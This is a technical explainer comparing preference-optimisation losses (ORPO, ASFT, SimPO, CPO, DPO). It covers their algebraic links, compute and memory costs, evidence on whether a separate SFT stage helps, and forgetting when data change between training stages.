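$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log P_w - \lambda\Big[\log\sigma\big(\log \tfrac{P_w}{1-P_w}\big) + \log\sigma\big(-\log \tfrac{P_l}{1-P_l}\big)\Big]$$

P_w and P_l are short for the length-normalised probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show that this is simpler than it looks. The logistic function undoes the log-odds, so the first term in the brackets is log P_w and the second is log(1 − P_l). The whole loss becomes

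$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log P_w - \lambda\log(1-P_l)$$

This is ordinary SFT with extra weight on the chosen answer, plus a penalty that grows as the rejected answer becomes likely.

The same algebra links it to ORPO. Writing out the odds ratio gives

$$\sigma(\log \mathrm{OR}) = \frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)}$$

Taking minus the logarithm splits the fraction into three parts, two of which are ASFT's preference term:

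$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} + \lambda\log\big(P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big)$$

The expression inside the last logarithm is the probability that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities P_w and P_l happens. It can't exceed one, so its logarithm is never positive, and ORPO's loss is never above ASFT's. In the worked example, ASFT's preference term is 0.916 + 0.357 = 1.273. Adding the logarithm, log 0.46 = −0.777, gives ORPO's 0.496.

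Both preference terms therefore contain −log P_w, which is the SFT loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that the separate SFT term may be redundant. They test this by moving that term into its own stage, and their results favour two stages.

The shared log-likelihood has less effect in ORPO than in ASFT, however, because ORPO's extra logarithm partly cancels it. ORPO's preference term depends only on the odds ratio, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. In ASFT, a fall in the chosen answer's probability is hard to offset. If the rejected answer's probability, P_l, is 0.3, reducing it to zero lowers the preference term by only 0.357. ASFT thus replaces the anchor with the SFT term plus a second copy of that term, weighted by λ.

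Gorbatovski and colleagues also say that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's. That is true if ASFT's loss reaches zero, where the two losses coincide. On real data it doesn't reach zero, and since ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's, lowering it only limits how high ORPO's loss can be.

Neither method originally had a β. Gorbatovski and colleagues add one that scales the log-odds inside the logistic function and does not measure distance from another model. When β is small, updates stay large even after the model has separated the answers.

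### SimPO and CPO

SimPO drops the reference model but adds no SFT term. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which is log P in the notation above, multiplies this by β, and requires the chosen answer to win by a target margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log P_w - \beta\log P_l - \gamma\big)$$

Meng and colleagues chose this score because it is close to the one that guides the model when it generates text. DPO scores an answer relative to the reference model. If the reference makes a rejected answer ten times as likely as the chosen one, a model that reduces that ratio to five lowers its DPO loss but still makes the rejected answer more likely. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

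The margin keeps the gradient larger on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and no margin, the worked example has a loss of 0.446 and a gradient weight of 0.36 before multiplying by β. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.928 and the weight to 0.60. As the margin grew, answer quality first improved and then declined.

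Differentiating the losses for the same pair of answers shows how differently the methods treat it:

| Loss | Weight on raising the chosen answer | Weight on lowering the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 1 | 0 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| ASFT, λ = 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 1.65 | 0.56 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

SimPO's loss gives equal weight to raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. It allows the chosen answer to lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more, and it has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from the SFT model in practice. They credit this to a small learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects, and the general ability of large models to learn new data without losing what they knew. A developer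 controls the first two but can only hope that the third holds for a given model.

CPO (contrastive preference optimization), which comes from research on machine translation, takes a more direct route from DPO. If the reference gives every answer the same probability, its two terms in DPO's loss cancel. CPO keeps what remains and adds an SFT term, which λ multiplies here:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

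Its first term is the loss that Liu and colleagues got by removing the reference from DPO. Removing the reference is equivalent to using a uniform one, which carries no information about which answers make sense, so the SFT term has to supply that information.

Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can also be read as DPO with a uniform reference, though "uniform" has a slightly different meaning than it does for CPO. If the reference makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely, its average log-probability per token is the same for every answer, so it cancels from SimPO's loss. It would not cancel from CPO's loss, which uses the total log-probability, because that total falls with length. CPO needs a reference that makes all answers equally likely regardless of length.

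### Length normalisation and the shortcut it leaves open

ORPO, ASFT and SimPO average the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, whereas CPO adds them up. Every extra token lowers the sum, so a longer answer can score lower even when its tokens are more probable on average. Suppose the chosen answer has 50 tokens with an average probability of 0.4, and the rejected one has 20 tokens with an average of 0.3. The chosen answer's total log-probability is −45.8, against −24.1 for the rejected one. To match the rejected answer's total, the chosen answer's average probability would have to rise to about 0.62.

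Meng and colleagues argue that scoring an answer by its total log-probability forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the chosen answer is the longer one. Judges often favour longer answers, so such pairs are common. When they removed length normalisation from SimPO, the model wrote longer and worse answers. DPO also uses totals, but it subtracts the reference model's total for the same answer, so both answers' scores start at zero regardless of length.

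Averaging removes this shortcut but may create another, according to *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024). Gupta and colleagues conjecture that models tend to be more certain per token in longer coherent answers. In their plots of two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, average uncertainty on UltraFeedback answers does fall with length. If the conjecture holds, a short version of a poor answer has a lower average log-probability than a long one. The loss rewards low averages for rejected answers, so the model can lower it by learning to make poor answers shorter, without learning what makes them poor.

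The text of a rejected answer in a fixed dataset can't change, so the shortcut would have to work through the marker that ends an answer. Raising that marker's probability partway through a rejected answer takes probability from the token that actually follows, which lowers the answer's score. This is plausible, but there are many other ways to lower the score. The plot supports the premise about length and certainty, but it doesn't show a model taking the shortcut during training.

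Gupta and colleagues counter it with a penalty on early endings:

$$\lambda\, P(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\; T-|y|)$$

Here |y| is the answer's length, λ is the weight on this penalty, and T is a target length, set to the length of the longest answer to the same prompt. If the answers to a prompt have 50 and 200 tokens, the model is penalized for ending the first one at token 50, in proportion to the 150 missing tokens, but not for ending the second. The penalty applies to chosen answers as well as rejected ones, so it also discourages the model from ending a good short answer. A developer who wants concise answers would have to choose T carefully.

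### What the savings amount to

Hong and colleagues report that ORPO halves the number of models and forward passes, but they give no timings. A forward pass, which computes the probabilities, takes roughly half as much computation as a backward pass, which computes the gradients. The frozen reference model needs only forward passes, so removing it saves no backward passes.

If a forward pass on one answer counts as one unit of computation and a backward pass as two, ORPO uses six units per preference pair, three for each answer. DPO uses eight, because it also runs the reference model forward on each answer. Removing the reference therefore saves about a quarter of the computation, close to the 20% cut in run time that Meng and colleagues measured for SimPO.

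Similar arithmetic explains why the memory saving is small. In a common set-up, with 16-bit weights and the Adam optimizer, training takes around 16 bytes per parameter for the model being trained and two for the frozen reference copy. For eight billion parameters, that is around 128 gigabytes for the model and 16 gigabytes for the copy. Dropping the copy therefore saves about 11%, before counting the memory for intermediate results. SimPO's measured saving was about 10%.

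Dropping the SFT stage saves more compute if the number of epochs stays the same. An epoch of SFT on the chosen answers takes three units per pair, so one epoch of SFT and one of DPO take 11, against six for an epoch of ORPO. Running ORPO for more epochs can easily reverse this. For their smaller models, Hong and colleagues ran SFT for one epoch and DPO for three, but ORPO for ten, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The full schedules require 27 units per pair for SFT and DPO and 60 for ORPO. Their Mistral models needed only one epoch of ORPO.

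The most recent measurements go against ORPO. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, compared it with SFT, DPO and their own method, COALA, and found that ORPO took the longest to complete an epoch. They report the following computation on a dataset of about 65,000 preference pairs from tutoring conversations, in trillions of operations:

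| Model | SFT | DPO | ORPO | COALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,492 | 9,285 | 11,242 | 1,580 |
| Dolphin 7B | 2,804 | 10,091 | 12,117 | 1,795 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,851 | 10,253 | 12,353 | 1,805 |

ORPO used 20 to 21% more computation than DPO on all three models, and about 20% more on two much smaller ones. Judging by the number of passes, it should have used less. Feng and Pilanci don't report training times or explain the difference. The consistent ratio suggests that the difference comes from how the two methods were set up rather than from noise.

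The absolute figures also look too low. Training a model with eight billion parameters takes at least 30 billion operations per token, so 12,353 trillion operations would cover only a few tokens per pair. The table is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating compute requirements. If its columns are comparable, SFT followed by DPO takes 13,104 trillion operations on Llama, and ORPO from the base model takes about 6% fewer. Running SFT before ORPO uses more compute than SFT followed by DPO.

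These runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With LoRA, DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model as the reference, because switching off the added matrices recovers the starting model. ORPO therefore saves little memory over DPO in this setup.

COALA also has no reference model, but its much lower figures come mostly from leaving the language model frozen. It trains only a small network on top, which then helps to choose among candidate tokens as the model generates text.

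### Precomputing the reference's log-probabilities

DPO can avoid most of the memory and compute that the reference model requires without changing its loss. The reference is frozen and the preference pairs are fixed, so the reference's log-probability for each answer is constant. A developer can run the reference over the dataset once, store the two log-probabilities for each pair and remove the model from memory. For UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs, these take up about half a megabyte. Training then needs one model and two forward passes per pair, as with ORPO or SimPO.

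Precomputing removes the memory advantage of a reference-free loss at once, but how much of the time advantage it removes depends on how often the developer reuses the precomputed values. In the units above, one epoch of DPO takes eight units per pair with or without precomputing, since the reference still has to read every answer once. Over three epochs, ordinary DPO takes 24 units per pair, precomputed DPO takes 20, and a reference-free loss takes 18.

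Searching for good settings makes the difference even smaller, because the reference model's log-probabilities don't change with β or the learning rate. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for most methods. For 24 one-epoch runs, precomputing the log-probabilities once would add two units to 144, or about 1.4%.

Precomputing stops working when the answers or the reference change during training. With on-policy data, each new answer has to be run through the reference. The same is true of a KL penalty on the model's own samples, as in PPO or HyPO. If the reference changes at every step, stored values are immediately out of date. If it changes only occasionally, the developer can recompute them after each update, which takes another pass through the dataset.

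## Does one stage produce as good a model as two?

In 2024, Hong and colleagues reported that ORPO, which uses one stage, produced better models than SFT followed by DPO. They trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2. The model trained with SFT alone beat GPT-4 in 0.11% of comparisons, or about one in the whole benchmark. SFT followed by DPO raised this to 0.78%, and ORPO from the base model reached 6.35%. These win rates are not corrected for response length.

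Mistral 7B reached 11.33% after one epoch of ORPO, and 12.20% with a cleaned version of the dataset. Zephyr, a Mistral 7B model that a team at Hugging Face trained with SFT on conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, scored 10.99% in its better version. Each score is uncertain by about one point, so ORPO roughly tied with the two-stage model, in a single run and without the SFT conversations.

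The gap on Phi-2 is much larger, but Hong and colleagues trained that two-stage baseline themselves. When they trained Llama-2 7B with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, they could not evaluate its outputs either before or after DPO. They took this as support for ORPO, which brought the same base model to 9.44%. But Meta had already trained Llama-2 in stages, with SFT and then RLHF, and its 7B chat model scored 4.96%. Since staged training can work on Llama-2, the failure probably came from the settings Hong and colleagues used. The very low baseline on Phi-2 may have the same cause.

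Hong and colleagues also compared the methods on three small OPT models, using a reward model to judge the answers. On Anthropic's dialogue data, ORPO won 41.7% of comparisons with DPO at 125 million parameters and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, its win rate rose from 48.8% to 57.8%. These results suggested that ORPO might do even better on larger models. One drawback was that ORPO's answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's.

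### A controlled comparison on one dataset

Gorbatovski and colleagues, who worked out the algebra linking ORPO to ASFT, ran a more careful test. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B only on UltraFeedback. For SFT, they used the chosen answers from its preference pairs, so the two-stage models learned from no extra data. They compared the original one-stage losses with versions that run SFT first and then train on the preference term alone. They also tested running SFT first and keeping the SFT term in the second-stage loss.

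The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. A language model judges the responses in both.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT alone | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Base | ORPO | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Base | ASFT | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT | ORPO, SFT term kept | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT | ASFT, SFT term kept | 11.4% | 7.5% |
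| SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

One-stage ORPO scored more than twice as high as SFT alone, so its preference term clearly helped. But it scored about nine points below both two-stage ORPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a large gap given that the reported uncertainty of each score is under one point. Two-stage ORPO and DPO were too close to separate on that benchmark, although DPO was ahead on ArenaHard. Adding a separate SFT stage improved ASFT by only 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.

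The two-stage models had no advantage in tuning or computation. For the one-stage runs, the team tried three learning rates, four values of λ from 0.1 to 1, and either one or two epochs, which makes 24 settings per loss. The two-stage runs had one epoch of SFT and one of preference training, with three learning rates tried for the preference training. Two epochs of ORPO take 12 units per pair by the earlier count of forward and backward passes, compared with nine for SFT followed by ORPO's preference term and 11 for SFT followed by DPO.

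The one-stage search may still have been too narrow. ORPO did best from the base model with λ at 1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, the highest values in the grid, so higher values might work better. The one-stage runs also had no adjustable β, and tuning β later added about 3.5 points to two-stage ORPO. Either change might narrow the nine-point gap, but closing it would take a large improvement.

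Running SFT first didn't help ORPO when its SFT term was kept. It scored 13.4%, about the same as when it started from the base model. The improvement came from dropping the SFT term once SFT was finished. The gradient weights in the earlier table suggest a reason. At λ = 1, ORPO had a weight of 1.65 on raising the chosen answer and 0.56 on lowering the rejected one. Without the SFT term, the first weight falls to 0.65, so updates focus on the difference between the answers rather than mostly on imitating the chosen one again.

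Using one dataset for both stages makes the comparison clean, but it also makes the SFT term unusually redundant after SFT, because the model has already learned from those same answers. The SFT term might be more useful if it drew on other examples, which joint SFT and DPO training allows, but this test doesn't cover that case.

The choice of SFT data seems to have mattered less for the two-stage models. In later experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat, a separate set of about 208,000 conversations, before preference training on UltraFeedback. With this SFT data, ORPO's preference term scored about 24.8% before they tuned β, close to the 24.1% in the main test.

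### Ranking type, the reference ratio and β

Once every method had a separate SFT stage, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, each at the best settings they had found for it, to see which features of the losses mattered. The methods differ in whether the score includes the reference model, as DPO's ratio of probabilities does, and in whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately.

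IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero are also related to DPO. The best length-controlled scores on Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

| Method | Ranking | Reference in the score? | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | No | 28.25% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 28.18% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 27.65% |
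| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 26.82% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 23.21% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 23.19% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 23.15% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 20.82% |

All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a random split would put the four best in the pairwise group 1 time in 70. Among the pairwise methods, the two without a reference model averaged 27.95% and the two with one averaged 27.5%. With a separate SFT stage, ORPO's preference term did as well as DPO, so its odds ratio and lack of a reference model can't explain ORPO's lower score from the base model.

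Mistral 7B showed the same division between pairwise and pointwise methods. But the type of ranking doesn't always matter. With Llama 3.2 3B, the average difference on AlpacaEval 2 was only half a point, and nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons on Reddit summaries.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Suppose a prompt leads the model to give both answers high scores. A pairwise loss is the same whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11, because the gap is one in both cases. A pointwise loss still pushes the rejected answer's score down, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

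To test this idea, they trained tiny networks to rank pairs of artificial answers and added the same bonus to both answers for half the prompts. The two kinds of loss were equally accurate without the bonus. With the bonus, pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, but not in larger ones. This supports the explanation for the toy problem, but a network with a handful of hidden units is very different from a language model.

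Tuning β, rather than leaving it at 1, helped both losses that use odds. On Llama 3.1 8B, it added 3.5 points for ORPO's preference term and 8.3 for ASFT's. On the Reddit summaries, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points, with ASFT rising from roughly 44%, only modestly above the SFT model's 36%, to 87%. A comparison that leaves β out can make a loss look much worse than it is.

Some evidence suggests that the reference matters. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that reference-free methods led those with a reference by two to four points on one model with eight billion parameters. On another, all the methods were within 0.6 points. The order of the methods was the same whether or not SFT came first. However, the scores measure how often a model ranks a preference pair correctly, and all are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

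### How much SFT is enough?

A separate SFT stage can be small. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT checkpoints on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then applied every preference method to each checkpoint and to the base model. With 5 to 10% of the conversations, or about 10,000 to 21,000 examples, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full dataset. All of them did substantially worse when applied directly to the base model.

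DPO and IPO did better than the other methods when SFT data were scarcest, at 1 to 5% of UltraChat. Both use a reference model, which might help keep a poorly prepared model stable. But the reference can't be the whole explanation, because at 3%, ASFT, which has no reference, beat the three pointwise methods that do. It also beat ORPO and SimPO. All runs used settings tuned on the full SFT checkpoint, so some methods may have done badly with little SFT data because they needed different settings.

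*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), an independent study of more than 1,000 training runs, also found that a small amount of SFT helps a lot. The study fixed the total number of training examples and varied the split between SFT and preference training, mostly with DPO. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, combining the two did best, often with most of the examples going to preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them for SFT.

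Preference training straight from the base model did poorly, especially in mathematics. Giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT first improved results by 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers read 50 answers from each model to see why. The base model often gave an answer with no working, even when instructed to show steps. DPO on 10,000 pairs led it to show some working but didn't teach it the required format. Replacing 1,000 of those pairs with SFT examples largely fixed the problem.

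DPO's reference model probably contributed to the problem. When the reference is a base model that rarely writes out intermediate steps, DPO discourages the trained model from moving towards answers that include them. Lowering β weakened this effect and improved the mathematics scores slightly. On instruction following and summarisation, where the required style was closer to the base model's, larger models eventually improved without SFT.

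This is evidence against skipping SFT, but it doesn't directly test merging SFT with preference training. Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO from the base model with no SFT term, whereas ORPO includes an SFT loss on the chosen answers throughout training. Starting from the base model should therefore hurt ORPO less, and other experiments suggest that it does.

### Where a merged loss holds up

Feng and Pilanci ran preference training both with and without SFT first in their tests of COALA. They conclude that DPO needs an SFT model to work well, and that without one it often fails to beat a large SFT model. ORPO depended least on SFT. They describe COALA as competitive without exhaustive fine-tuning. But their main tables cover only models that had SFT first, so it's hard to tell how much worse each method did without it.

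In those tables, DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than ORPO in all nine combinations of three large models and three datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 40.7% against ORPO's 23.9% on tutoring conversations, and 18.9% against 12.9% on UltraFeedback. ORPO's loss still contained its SFT term in these runs, so the setup resembles the one that did badly in the controlled comparison.

Feng and Pilanci also asked 107 people to choose the best of four answers, one from each method, which is a useful check because the main results elsewhere depend on language models as judges. On tutoring questions, people chose DPO's answers 28.8% of the time, SFT's 16.6% and ORPO's 15.5%. On film reviews, they chose DPO's 24.8% of the time, SFT's 12.4% and ORPO's 20.1%. The uncertainty is seven to nine points for most of these figures, so people's preference for DPO over ORPO is less certain than the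 automated scores suggest. The comparison also tests ORPO after SFT, rather than as a replacement for it.

*From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of software vulnerability detection, shows that whether ORPO or DPO performs better can depend on the quality of the SFT model. After one epoch of SFT, ORPO beat DPO. After five epochs, DPO beat ORPO, because the extra SFT improved DPO's success rate by 34.9% in relative terms and ORPO's by only 14.5%. A developer with a weak SFT model might therefore choose ORPO, even though DPO would perform better with a stronger SFT model.

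Other results favour ORPO's loss but don't show that it can replace SFT. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared preference losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after SFT on UltraChat. ORPO had the highest average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests with fixed answers in areas such as mathematics and instruction following. This is consistent with ORPO's poor AlpacaEval score after SFT, because AlpacaEval measures which answers a judge prefers, and continued imitation may improve correctness more than it improves appeal.

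Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested 20 preference losses on an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each. ORPO scored highest on GSM8K, with 53.9% compared with 49.8% for DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Plain SFT on reference solutions scored 54.4% in a related experiment, so ORPO's lead over DPO may have come from its SFT term.

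*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports a similar result on code infilling, in which a model has to fill a gap in a program and stop at the right place. It reports that ORPO tied with SFT trained on the chosen answers alone, while DPO trained on the same pairs collapsed. DPO can favour any completion that differs from the rejected one, including completions that run past the gap. ORPO's SFT term avoids this by teaching the model where to stop. But if plain SFT does as well as ORPO, the preference term has added little.

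*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found almost no difference between the approaches in a small experiment where models had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. DPO alone reached 89.46% accuracy, SFT alone 89.87%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each figure comes from a single run. The task also suits DPO unusually well, because with only two possible labels, lowering the probability of the wrong one does much the same as raising the probability of the right one. In open-ended conversation, a model can become less likely to give a bad answer without becoming more likely to give a good one.

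### Larger models and fresh answers

The controlled comparison between one and two stages covers only an 8-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, where they could check the answers without a judge. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 24.0% across six tests after SFT, and 32.8% with either DPO or ORPO's preference term. This supports their finding that ORPO can match DPO, but every preference run started from an SFT model, so they did not test one-stage training at that size or on those problems.

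Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. In Li's experiments, SimPO scored lowest of the main offline methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) and highest at seven billion (85.8%). SFT fell from first to last, and its 76.4% at seven billion was barely above the 75.8% of the model it started from. Li did not include ORPO in the larger runs. If its earlier lead did come from imitation, it might also have disappeared.

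More SFT doesn't always help a model that has already had plenty. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) compares SFT followed by an iterative preference method, Direct Nash Optimization, with running that method directly on an instruction-tuned model. Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 44.9% with the SFT stage and 45.3% without it. Mistral scored lower with SFT, possibly because the SFT itself had made the model worse. These results support using fewer stages when a developer starts from someone else's instruction-tuned model. They don't show that a base model can do without SFT, because the instruction-tuned models had already learned to answer requests.

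The controlled comparison also used a fixed set of preference pairs, but developers can now collect new pairs during training. Mistral AI trains its Ministral 3 models with SFT and then an online version of DPO (*Ministral 3*, 2026). The model in training writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranks them. Mistral AI found that this method matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or offline DPO.

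That result gives a practical reason to keep some SFT first, though it doesn't compare one stage with two. In online training, the model learns from its own answers, so it has to write answers worth comparing. A base model asked to explain the Moon landing to a child may produce two continuations of a web page, and choosing between them would teach it little about how to explain the landing.

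## What goes wrong when the data change between stages?

Most preference datasets are fixed in advance, and their answers often come from models other than the one being trained. The prompts and goals can also change between stages, for example when SFT teaches general conversation and preference training focuses on safety.

These changes cause different problems. Suppose SFT has taught a model to explain things to children. If preference training then uses the Moon prompt with two answers borrowed from another company's chatbot, the task is still familiar, but training is less effective because the model would never have written either answer. If preference training instead uses the model's own answers to questions about dangerous chemicals, the model no longer practises explaining things to children and may forget how.

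### Preference answers from another model

DPO on a pair of answers may change little about what the model does write if it would hardly ever write either answer. Small differences in probability per token compound over the length of an answer. For example, if a model gives the tokens of its own 100-token answers an average probability of 0.8, and those of 100-token answers from another source 0.5, it is about 10²⁰ times as likely to write a given answer of its own as a given answer from the other source.

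Borrowed pairs can still teach the model general lessons, such as using short words with a six-year-old. They are less useful for correcting the model's own particular mistakes. If the model tends to tell children that the Moon makes its own light, and no borrowed answer contains this claim, no pair penalises it. DPO's anchor also constrains fewer of the model's own answers when the pairs are borrowed.

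Xu, Fu and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They ran DPO on a public set of safety preferences, starting from a model whose SFT data came from elsewhere. DPO made the model much safer when they first ran extra SFT on answers from the preference dataset, which moved the model closer to the preference pairs. Sampling new answers from the model and ranking them with a reward model made it safer still, as the pairs were then more like the model's own output. PPO, which always learns from the model's own samples, beat DPO throughout their tests. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since developers such as Mistral AI run DPO online, but they suggest that the SFT stage also brings the model closer to the preference data before DPO begins. A single-stage method has to do this while learning the preferences.

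Answers from other models don't always hurt DPO, though. RLHF Book's *From Research to Practice* describes an 8-billion-parameter student model that started at 76.0% on school mathematics problems. The training answers came from two weaker models, with three billion and one billion parameters. SFT on the three-billion model's answers lowered the student's score to 70.3%, and SFT on the one-billion model's answers lowered it to 46.4%. DPO on pairs that ranked the three-billion model's answers above the one-billion model's raised the student's score to 81.5%. The proposed explanation is that DPO learns from the difference in quality within a pair, whereas SFT copies the answers along with their flaws.

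Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in the source of its answers, and it also lowers the probability of bad answers. In a newer study, *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated these two differences by testing on-policy and offline methods, each with and without learning from bad answers. The two on-policy methods reached higher accuracy on the new task, drifted less from the starting model and kept more of its earlier knowledge, so learning from bad answers did not explain why that knowledge was protected.

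### When better SFT leads to worse reinforcement learning

The same mismatch can arise between SFT and reinforcement learning, because SFT usually trains a model on another model's solutions, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. They trained smaller models on about 100,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-8B, using several versions of the SFT loss, then ran the same reinforcement learning on every checkpoint.

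The ranking of the checkpoints often changed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the version trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability scored best after SFT but worst after reinforcement learning, below ordinary SFT. Scoring each SFT checkpoint on many attempts per puzzle, or on a majority vote among its answers, didn't reliably predict the final ranking either.

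This weakens one argument for separate stages, that a developer can inspect the SFT model before continuing. The checkpoint is still useful, but its score may be a poor predictor of how well the next stage will go. A short trial of the next stage would be a better test, but more expensive.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, PEAR, keeps both stages and reweights the SFT loss. At each token, it asks how plausible the rest of the solution is for the model in training, compared with the model that wrote it. The weight on the token at position t is

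$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

where T is the length of the solution, π_data is the model that wrote it, and γ is a discount of at most one that limits the effect of distant tokens.

Suppose a solution ends with the tokens A, B and C. The model that generated it gave B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.8, while the model in training gives them 0.1 and 0.2. With γ = 1, A gets a weight of about 0.03, B gets 0.25, and C gets full weight because nothing follows it. The model in training therefore learns little from tokens whose continuations it would be unlikely to produce. Multiplying many ratios makes the weights erratic, so PEAR clips extreme values and can also compute weights for blocks of tokens or whole solutions.

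In the largest reported gains, PEAR raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy on the puzzles after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 5% to 35% with eight attempts per problem. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the second gain is about nine problems. PEAR needs the probability of each token under the model that generated the data, but Zhang and colleagues report that it also works with stand-in models when those probabilities are unavailable.

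### Why new prompts cause forgetting

Forgetting happens because the later stage changes the same weights as the earlier stage, but its loss contains no term for the earlier stage's examples. If the later stage trains only on questions about chemicals, the model can get worse at explaining the Moon landing without any increase in the loss.

The reference model still has the earlier behaviour, but it offers only partial protection. DPO compares the trained model with the reference model only on the preference pairs, and PPO compares them only on answers to the PPO prompts, so neither measures what happens to the Moon answer. Fernando and colleagues argue on this basis that a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting when the data change.

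Their theorem makes the problem precise for one kind of example. Its proof uses a model with a single adjustable number, θ, one preference pair and one SFT example. The two examples have different prompts, and each prompt has only two possible answers. The model's probabilities are

$$\pi(\text{chosen answer}) = \sigma(-\theta/2), \qquad \pi(\text{SFT answer}) = \sigma(\theta/2)$$

so lowering θ helps with the preference pair and hurts with the SFT example. With equal weights on the two losses, the best compromise is θ = −5. Given enough steps, DPO pushes θ below −10. SFT then pushes it back up, past the compromise, to zero or higher. At zero the combined loss is already about a quarter of a point above the best possible value. More training doesn't close this gap, because neither stage has any reason to stop at the compromise.

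The theorem shows only that such datasets exist, and it covers only DPO followed by SFT. The example is also extreme, since a model with one parameter can't treat two prompts separately, while a language model has billions of parameters. When Fernando and colleagues looked for similar conflicts in their real datasets, even the closest prompts resembled each other mainly in sentence structure. Some similar prompts had quite different answers, but they call this evidence less conclusive than the constructed example.

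### Alternating between SFT and DPO

Fernando and colleagues propose two algorithms that use both datasets in a single run but compute only one loss at most steps. In ALRIGHT, each step is a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise. On average, this has the same effect as minimising their mixed SFT and DPO loss with the same λ. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the gap to the best compromise shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

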